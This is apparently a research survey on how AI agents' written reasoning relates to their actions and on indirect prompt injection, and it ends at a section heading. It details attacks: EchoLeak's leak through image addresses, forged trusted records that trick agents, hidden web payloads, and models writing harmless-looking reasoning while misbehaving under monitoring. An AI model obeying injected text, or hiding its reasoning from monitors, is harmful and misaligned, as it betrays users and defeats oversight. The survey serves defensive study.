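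While looking for a deadline in another e-mail, DeepSeek-R1 came across a planted note in the preview. It wrote that the note seemed to require a click to reveal the content, and it clicked. The researchers describe this as rationalising, but the reasoning may be an accurate account of how the note led to the click. Because it mentions the note, an investigator who read it would know at once which text to examine.

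Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a fake policy notice in one run. In a related task, where the planted text was friendly instead of official, it told the user that the content looked suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash was shown the same planted text in two runs with the same set-up. In one run it clicked the link, reasoning that the page told it to, and in the other it dismissed the link as a distraction. The written reasoning from each run makes sense of what the agent did in that run, but it would not have let a reader predict what the same agent did in the other.

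An agent can also write down a risk and go ahead anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a signal for cases where the reasoning explicitly mentions risk and the agent still makes a forbidden tool call. The signal relies on fixed word patterns, so it misses risks phrased in other ways, and it works only when the model's reasoning is visible.

### Reasons, beliefs and bets

To check an agent's stated reasons against its actions on a larger scale, researchers need a task where they can work out what a good reason would be. Poker is convenient because a program can calculate a player's chance of winning.

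Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to test separately whether an agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that decision. The action almost always matched the stated decision. When agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Extracting decisions from free text instead gave a measured mismatch rate of 22–26%, largely because of extraction errors. Most of the actual failures were stated decisions that didn't follow from the reasoning. When Haiku misapplied a rule it had stated, it erred towards caution 99.5% of the time.

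*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents say, believe and do. Six models played Texas Hold'em against each other and against simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, the agent wrote a short reason and declared its move. It also scored each opponent on traits such as aggressiveness and updated the scores as play went on. A language model then checked the reasons against the action and the facts of the game.

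Across 2,427 decisions, the auditor classed 31% of reasons as rationalised before any shared cards were dealt, and 61% once the first three had been dealt. It classed 77% of reasons for high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 38% for other actions. A separate check with fixed rules found a smaller increase when the shared cards appeared, from 15% to 27%.

The profiles did affect play. When the researchers changed only one trait score, the agents' decisions changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes went in the expected direction. These scores are written down, so an investigator can edit one and rerun the decision. An investigator could run the same test on the purchasing agent's memory note.

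The rationalisation figures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that their auditors became less reliable in the more complex stages, so part of the rise may be auditor error. The fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that they counted risk itself as a fault. More fundamentally, the audit compares a reason with the state of the game, not with the cause of the action. If an agent bets because it overestimates its hand, and gives the strength of the hand as its reason, it has reported the true cause, but the auditor can still mark the reason as contradicting the odds.

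### Accurate reasoning from a false fact

An agent's written reasoning can be faithful and still rest on false information. Suppose the page for a supplier, Birch, promises a three-year warranty, but the real one lasts a year. The agent reads the page, writes that Birch meets the policy's preference, and orders from Birch for that reason. Its reasoning is faithful, since a page with the true figure would have changed the order. Someone has to check the warranty itself to find the error, because neither a closer reading of the reasoning nor a perfect test of faithfulness would reveal it.

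Suppose the warranty is real, but the agent chose Birch because of the memory note and wrote only about the warranty. This reasoning is true but unfaithful, like the recruiter's note about the missing certificate. Checking the facts would not reveal the problem, but removing the memory note and running the agent again could show whether it affected the choice. Reasoning can also be both false and unfaithful. These errors can last beyond the run. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory, where later steps may build on it.

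DeepSeek-R1's click on the planted button looks more like the first case. If its written reasoning accurately reflected why it clicked, its mistake was believing the note. A faithful trace therefore helps against an attack even when the agent falls for it, because the trace shows which text misled the agent.

### For and against monitoring the reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for monitoring models' written reasoning, which they call a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Hard tasks often require a model to write out intermediate steps, because it can't do all the work internally. A model that needs those steps for something harmful will then leave evidence of it in the text. The reasoning can be incomplete and still be monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect the misbehaviour from what is written.

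The file-moving agent fits this argument, since it lost track of the lock without its written steps. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Without it, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. Harder tasks mostly still required written reasoning. But the length of task that models can complete half the time without it has doubled about every year for six years. The paper's median estimates put that length above 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty.

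Three minutes is enough for many of the choices that matter here. A person can compare two suppliers' prices and warranties in that time, and following an instruction to click a button takes hardly any thought. The argument from necessity therefore applies most strongly to long, complicated schemes and least to simple choices influenced by a web page. The hint studies and the case for monitoring can also both be right. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing any steps, so a model that doesn't mention the hint might still have to write down a plan that takes an hour.

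Researchers disagree about how much easier it is to monitor a model when it needs its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to complete a task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, while a 2026 paper is titled *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

Training can also change what an agent's written reasoning contains. According to Hao and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained under chain-of-thought monitoring can write harmless-looking reasoning while misbehaving. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning may therefore change what it writes without changing how it acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) claims, however, that training can improve monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of its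 model GPT-6 Astra had decreased.

All of this assumes that someone can see the reasoning. *Beyond Training* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic returned it in full, as a summary written by a model, or not at all, depending on the settings, and that some of the company's newest models left it out by default. The manager may therefore be reading one model's summary of another's reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the memory note, either the agent or the summariser may have left it out.

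## How outside text redirects an agent

The manager never saw the long passage on Birch's web page, but the purchasing agent read all of it before drafting a $37,600 order with Birch. If the passage included a line telling AI systems to choose Birch, someone with no access to the agent or the company's computers may have decided the purchase.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this kind of attack and named it indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on manipulating language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built, and showed that text placed in outside content could take over someone else's session. They compared reading retrieved text to running a stranger's program, because a language model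 receives instructions and data in the same form.

### From a web page to an order

The attack begins before the manager asks for anything, when someone puts text where the agent is likely to read it. Birch can edit its own page, and on many sites a customer could add text by posting a review. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who e-mail the text to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or who trick users into pasting it themselves. People may not be able to see the text. When Bing's chat read the page open in a user's browser, invisible instructions on that page still affected it.

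The text enters the context in the fourth round, when the agent opens Birch's page, and stays there for the rest of the run.

Next, the model treats the line as a request even though it is tagged as tool output. Measurements inside the models partly explain why. This step often fails, sometimes with text that the same model obeyed in another run. When it succeeds, the attacker may not need to spell out the details, since Greshake and colleagues found that a model given only a goal could work out how to pursue it.

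The model then writes a tool call, and the surrounding program carries it out with the company's permissions. A draft order that results from an injection looks the same to the order system as any other. The agent's tools also limit the damage, since an agent that can only draft orders can't pay for them.

Finally, the result becomes part of the context for the agent's next steps. Suppose the injected line also told the agent that it didn't need to compare prices. The agent would skip the price tool, Alder's price would never enter the context, and the closing message would recommend Birch on its warranty alone. That message would be a sensible summary of what the agent had read, so an investigator who started from the end of the run would find nothing wrong with the last step. The effect can also outlast the run if the agent saves a note about Birch. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats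 and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) therefore classifies attacks partly by whether they act within one model call, one session or several sessions.

### What happens to the manager's goal

An injection can replace the goal the manager gave the agent. Instead of drafting the laptop order, the agent might search the company's files for supplier contracts and e-mail them to a stranger. The manager would probably ask why no draft had arrived.

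Outside text can also add a second goal. The agent drafts a good order but also e-mails the contracts. Because the manager has the order they asked for, they have little reason to open the log, where the extra e-mail would be easy to spot.

An injection can also change how the agent pursues the original goal. The agent makes the same six tool calls as before but gives Birch's warranty more weight than it otherwise would. The log contains no suspicious action, and the manager can't tell from the order whether the agent would have chosen Birch anyway. Deleting the passage and rerunning the agent many times might show that the passage made the agent somewhat more likely to choose Birch, which is a much less satisfying answer than an e-mail that should never have been sent.

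This last effect doesn't require an instruction. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that follows exactly the steps its user intended but sends a bank transfer to an account number that an attacker supplied. The paper also identifies tool descriptions as a risk. The agent reads these before it calls any tool, so a malicious description can bias its choice of tools before any web page or e-mail enters the context.

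### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single e-mail could make it leak a company's internal information. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in detail.

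The attacker sends an employee an e-mail worded like an ordinary business request to a person, which gets it past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about their work, Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents, follows the instructions in it, and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software requests that address to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

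Microsoft had two more protections that should have stopped this. One removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative way. The other allowed images to load only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request.

EchoLeak added a goal to the employee's own, so Copilot could answer the question and leak the data in the same reply. Copilot didn't need to call a tool to send the data, because the software that displayed its answer sent it. An investigator who checked only Copilot's tool calls could therefore have missed the leak. The e-mail told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

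Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025. When it published an advisory in June, it said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

### False records instead of orders

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the model mistakes outside text for a record that a trusted tool produced. The text contains no instructions, and the model carries out the user's task correctly but relies on false facts.

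They divide the data in an agent's context into a trusted part, D_T, which the tools or the agent generate, and an untrusted part, D_U, which outsiders can write. In an e-mail, the sender's address is trusted and the body is untrusted. The attacker can only add text D_A to the untrusted part. Write I for the instructions, LLM(...) for the model's tool calls and answer, and X + D_A for X with the attacker's text embedded in it. The two kinds of attack are then:

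instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I + D_A, (D_T, D_U))

data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

The model acts almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions in an instruction injection, and almost as if a trusted tool had reported it in a data injection. Ranking instructions by role doesn't help against data injection, because the attacker adds no instruction to rank.

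A tool's results contain punctuation that marks where each item and field begins and ends. The attack works because a language model judges this structure from how the text looks, whereas ordinary software reads the punctuation by strict rules. If a comment contains text that resembles a second comment by another author, the model may read two comments where the tool returned one. The imitation often worked even with punctuation that ordinary software would have rejected.

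Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on real products, using three kinds of trusted record:

- **A button's identifier.** Web agents often receive a page as a list of numbered elements. A planted product review gave the number of the real "Buy Now" button to a fake button for reading more. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to read more and bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
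- **An author's name.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger's comment contains what looks like a comment by the maintainer, and the agent runs the stranger's command.
- **A completed check.** A developer asks the agent to review a code contribution and accept it if it is safe. The contribution's description contains a false record of the agent having already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent reviews the harmless version and accepts the malicious one.

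Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to the false author and the false check. By default, these coding agents ask the user before running a command, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the false record. A developer would read that the maintainer had recommended the command, which is probably an accurate account of why the agent proposed it. To discover the error, the developer would have to open the discussion and check who wrote the comment. Claude in Chrome also asks before clicking, but it didn't identify the element it was about to click.

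The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. If Birch's page contained a convincing record of a finished price check, with Alder at $990 per laptop, the agent might not call the price tool. It would then choose Birch as the cheaper supplier with the longer warranty, as the policy requires. If the page only claimed that Alder charges $990, the model could distrust the claim because it came from a rival supplier, but it would not have that reason to distrust a forged record that it mistook for its own price check.

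Choi and colleagues tested six models on their own by asking them simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about records that contained forged entries. With one common data format, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31–43% of cases. With lists of web page elements, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. All six models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

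The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data. Anyone can look up the format an open-source tool uses, but a format that exists only on a provider's servers is harder to learn. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that there was no public record of anyone using data injection outside research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had acknowledged the findings, but Choi told the outlet that his team had not heard of any fix.

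### Measuring attacks and useful work

An agent that refuses every task is safe from injection, so a test has to measure useful work as well as resistance to attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test that measures both. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, with tools that read and change the data in each. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while an attacker tries to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

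AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker's tasks, which makes 240 pairs. Slack adds 105 (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for a total of 629 in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. The attack text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an e-mail, and the agent comes across it while working on the user's task.

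After the run, fixed code checks what changed, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
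- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which it does what the attacker wanted.

These rates don't distinguish a replaced goal from an added one. An agent that pays the bill and then empties the account counts as a failure under attack and a success for the attacker, and so does an agent that empties the account without paying the bill. The attacker's tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues give as examples are also separate from the user's task, so the results reveal little about injections that only influence a choice between two suppliers.

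A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent was too weak to do what the attacker asked. For this reason, more capable models tended to be easier to attack in 2024. When not under attack, the best agents completed less than 66% of user tasks, and attacks on them succeeded in less than 25% of cases.

Both numbers are now badly out of date. When Choi and colleagues ran a slightly modified AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, the agent completed 86.5% of the ordinary tasks, and only 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded. But 49.1% of the 108 data injections they added succeeded against the same agent.

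Some of that gap may exist because AgentDojo's instruction injections had been public for some time, so developers could have trained against them or similar ones, whereas the data injections were new. Attacks adapted to a defence generally succeed more often than those in a fixed test set. Still, novelty alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 0.2% and 49.1%, and the defences failed in ways that fit Choi and colleagues' explanation. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, flagged none of the 108 data injections. A second model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. Because they did match, it flagged only 14 of the injections, and it gave the right reason for only one.

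Other protections reduced the attacks, at very different costs in useful work:

| Protection added to the GPT-5.2 agent | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules restricting tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

The random tags work because an outsider can't guess them. ChatGPT's Atlas browser withstood the attack on buttons for a similar reason, because it gives page elements random identifiers instead of sequential ones. The tags didn't help when the agent processed a whole list, for example when it added up an account's transactions and included a forged one in the total.

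AgentDojo also can't show what happens after the session ends. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

### Figures for current models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist manipulation. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools.

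| Model | Who published the figure | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

Schneier quotes Anthropic's figures without giving a safeguard setting. The two companies used different sets of attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates, and the 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't directly comparable to the 8.5% for Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the other. This weakly suggests that Opus 5 is harder to redirect than Astra, but a ratio from one set of attacks may not hold on another.

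OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. These tests come from the same automated attack programme that OpenAI used to train the model, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. However, the Gray Swan result covers instructions hidden in outside content and is only weak evidence of how Astra handles forged records.

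Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

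An attack is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the rate for 15 attempts. An attacker who can post many reviews, or whose page thousands of agents will visit, can make more than 15 attempts.

The type of task matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than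 others.

Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan what the agent reads, can account for most of the protection. VentureBeat also reported that, with reasoning turned on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that uses the same model without the developer's safeguards may therefore face a much higher attack success rate than the reported 0.5%.

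Opus 5 did better still, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But 129 scenarios can't rule out a small failure rate. Even if they were a random sample of what agents encounter on the web, a true attack success rate of about 2% would produce no successes in roughly one such test out of 14. Attackers also have no reason to limit themselves to attacks like those in the test.

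### What researchers found on the public web

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published results from separate searches for injections on ordinary websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises both. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Forcepoint looked for pages containing stock phrases that people use to address language models.

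Many of the injections were harmless. Some were jokes, such as an instruction for an AI system to write like a bird, and others were requests to remind users to check the facts. The malicious ones were meant to promote a website, stop AI systems from reading a page, steal passwords or keys, or delete files. The people who wrote them often hid the text from human readers by making it tiny, nearly transparent or part of the page's invisible code.

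Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes Forcepoint's examples in more detail. One page contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Another contained instructions for AI systems to credit a named consultant with the page's content and recommend hiring him. This second attack is close to what Birch's page might do to the purchasing agent, and it requires only a tool that reads web pages.

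Google found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are or how often agents followed the instructions in them. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

Searches like Forcepoint's are best at finding crude attacks. The EchoLeak e-mail was written like a message to a colleague and avoided the usual phrases, and a forged record contains no instruction for such a search to match. These results show no sophisticated campaigns, but that is encouraging mainly about attacks with obvious wording.

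## What internal measurements show about how models tell instructions from data

If an injected line on Birch's page changes the order, the purchasing agent has acted on text that arrived under a tool tag. The model may have failed to register that the line came from a web page, or it may have registered this and followed the line anyway. The log would look the same either way, but a developer would need to repair the two failures differently. Researchers measure the model's activations to tell them apart.

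### Probes and patches

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer updates a token's state using the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from these states. A researcher collects states from texts that have the property and texts that don't, and fits weights to tell them apart. The simplest version is a linear probe:

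z = w · h + b, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state at one layer and token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. The model stays unchanged. Since a weighted sum can't do much computation, a linear probe that works well shows that the information was already in the hidden state in a simple form.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. If two injected texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the injected text scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

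A probe can detect a property that has no effect on what the model does. For example, the purchasing agent's states almost certainly contain the language of Birch's page, but that doesn't mean the language influenced the order. A probe can also detect something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. If all the injected texts in its training set are long, it may have learned to detect length.

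Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a donor and a recipient. During the recipient run, the researcher replaces one hidden state with the donor run's state from the same layer and position. If the output changes to what the model produced for the donor, the model is sensitive to the state there.

Replacing a whole state transfers everything in it, so researchers who care about one property replace only part. They take the average state for texts with the property, subtract the average for texts without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d. The matrix P = d dᵀ picks out the part of a state that lies along d, and the patched state is:

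h′ = h + P(h_D − h)

where h is the recipient's state and h_D is the donor's. Suppose states had only two numbers and d pointed along the first. With h = (2, 5) and h_D = (8, 1), the patched state is (8, 5). The first number comes from the donor and the second stays as it was. A control patch does the opposite and gives (2, 1).

### Detecting injected instructions

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) made early use of hidden states to detect injections. Their tool, TaskTracker, records the last token's hidden state after the model processes the user's task alone, and again after it also processes the outside text. A linear probe then classifies the difference. They trained the probe on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

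One control makes it less likely that the probe detected only a question or a change of subject. Each clean text contained the same question as its injected counterpart, but as part of the ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). On the smallest model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.577 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23. At layer 23, the probe could therefore distinguish a question put to the model from one raised and answered within the text.

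TaskTracker's signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried it out, so the signal can show that an instruction is present but not whether the model obeyed it. On a harder private test set, which included long documents and tool use, the AUROC fell to 0.934, then rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

The main tests used single prompts, but Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied full agent runs, mostly in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo. They labelled each of the agent's turns by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. They trained probes on eight combinations of agent instructions, task environment and attack, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC was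 between 0.934 and 0.979 for eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same test results.

They also tested earlier versions of two of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or use tools. Probes still reached 0.964 and 0.945, so models seem to acquire most of this signal by learning to predict text.

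A probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B also detected injections in recordings of other models' runs, about as well as those models' own probes did. Dong and colleagues suggest using a small open model in this way to monitor a closed one. But if a different model can pick up the signal by reading the transcript, the signal largely reflects the text itself and is little evidence of what the acting model did with that text.

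To find out what the probes respond to, Dong and colleagues tested 128 candidate statements. They put a question at the start of each model's reasoning and measured which of two opposite statements the model favoured. Then they ranked the statements by how well the model's preference matched both the probe's score and the presence of an injection. "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked anywhere from 3rd to 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond.

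The purchasing policy is also a tool result that contains instructions for the agent, so a probe that responds to any instruction might be as likely to flag the policy as to flag an injection on Birch's page.

### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether models track who is speaking. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five role tags in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They then trained a probe to identify the surrounding tag from a token's hidden state. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could only learn how the tags changed the hidden states.

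Next, the researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role under the correct tags, and 83% without any tags. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning still got 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The probe was trained only on tags but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in much the same way and that style has more influence when they conflict.

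An injection on a web page is text that reads like a user's message but is tagged as tool output. Ye and colleagues reproduced this on four models by putting 200 real conversations under tool tags. Internal measurements still assigned the users' messages an average probability of 76–88% for the user role, and never more than 20% for the tool role. Position also mattered. On gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input registered as system text even without a tag, while a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in barely did.

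They then tested whether models comply more when this confusion is greater. In ordinary chats, they attached fake reasoning, written in the model's own style, to harmful requests. gpt-oss-20b complied with 61% of them. When the researchers rewrote the same argument in ordinary prose, it complied with 10%, and the text's average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. Across the models they tested, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

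Ye and colleagues gave a gpt-oss-20b agent web pages to summarise and hid in them an instruction to send out a private file. They kept the instruction fixed and varied only the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, they scored how strongly the instruction registered as user text before the agent wrote anything. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring band and 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after they accounted for which role the surrounding text claimed.

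Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion makes the attacks succeed. The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style makes the attacks succeed, since the argument stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the internal role signal, because rewriting changed both the signal and the model's behaviour and could have affected them separately. Testing the signal itself would require changing it inside the model while leaving the text alone.

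### Whether the user asked for it

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a probe could read before they edited models internally. In each prompt, the user asked the model either to carry out a command, such as a calculation, or to summarise a note containing that command. Both types of prompt were tested with and without quotation marks around the command. The 60 commands, each with six sets of wordings, two roles and two formats, gave 1,440 prompts.

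Quotation marks often indicate that text is only being discussed, so a probe might rely on them. In the strictest test, Yu and colleagues reversed the link between role and format after training, so that a probe relying on quotation marks would do badly. The probe's AUROC was still 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

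Ye and colleagues find that models confuse who is speaking, while Yu and colleagues find that models separate instructions from data quite well, even when the format is misleading. The two studies used different tests, so these findings may not conflict. In Yu's prompts, the command is always inside the user's own message and the user says openly what to do with it, so the model only has to understand the request. In Ye's tests, the text arrives under one role's tag and imitates another role.

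The purchasing agent could easily pass one test by distinguishing a request to summarise Birch's page from a request to follow the instructions on it, yet fail the other by mistaking a line on that page for a message from the manager because it sounds like one.

The four studies all measure something slightly different:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the probe could read |
|---|---|---|
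| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Outside text with or without an added task | Whether the model had met another instruction |
| Dong and colleagues | Tool results with or without an injection, during agent runs | Whether the latest result contained an injection |
| Ye and colleagues | Role tags on identical text, then style against tags | Which role the text resembled |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the user asked the model to carry out or summarise a command | Whether the user had authorised the command |

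None of these readings on its own shows what made the agent act.

### From a readable signal to a changed action

Yu and colleagues tested for an effect with 100 pairs of requests, in which one request needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. The model had to answer with the name of the right tool. At the last token before the answer, the researchers replaced the model's state with the state from the other request in the pair, the donor. They replaced either the whole state, only the part along the role direction (instruction versus data), or everything except that part. The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, switched to the donor's tool.

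| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the role can be read at earlier layers than those where editing it changes the action. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the gap is specific to the role signal, because replacing the entire state at layers 8 to 16 also had no effect on the choice. The earlier tokens' states still contained the original request, and later layers could presumably read it again from there.

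The results at layers 18 to 22 are harder to interpret. Both requests in a pair are genuine instructions from the user, so their states should differ little along a direction that represents only role. Yet swapping only the component along this direction nearly always changed which tool the model chose, so by layer 18 the direction must also carry information about the coming action. This may be because Yu and colleagues estimated the direction by comparing requests to carry out a command with requests to summarise it, which differ in the model's next action as well as in the command's role. Yu and colleagues say the patch shows that the model is sensitive to an edit, not how it uses the direction when unedited.

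For attacks, they used AgentDojo runs and estimated a different direction, by subtracting the average state in runs where the agent resisted the injection from the average in runs where it obeyed. They then edited new runs without a donor:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d

Here μ is the average value along d in harmless runs, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes a state only if its value along d exceeds μ. In 96 runs with Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time without an edit. Editing the last token before the action lowered the success rate to 31.3%, and editing the injected text lowered it to 28.1%. The same edit at a random token lowered it only to 83.3%.

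A probe could read the role direction well, but editing along it barely reduced attack success. In a separate set of 240 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, the success rate fell from 34.6% to 33.8%. Editing along a random direction lowered it to 34.2%, while editing along a direction estimated from other Slack attacks lowered it to 21.2%. This is the study's clearest evidence that a good probe doesn't identify a useful place to intervene.

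Even the useful directions worked only in the setting they came from. A direction for poisoned memories reduced the success rate of attacks through memory from 62.4% to 18.5%, but a direction learned from tool outputs hardly affected it. A direction from the Slack environment barely changed the success rate of attacks in the office workspace (31.2% to 30.5%). The purchasing agent reads a knowledge base, its memory, web pages and a price tool, so it might need a separate direction for each.

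Editing one token at layer 24 worked less well in longer runs. Attacks succeeded in 25% of the runs the researchers classed as one step long, but in 84.1% of those with three or more steps, which is close to the overall rate without any edit. Editing the whole tool output worked much better, probably because the injected text stays in the context and the model can return to it.

### Recognising an injection and following it

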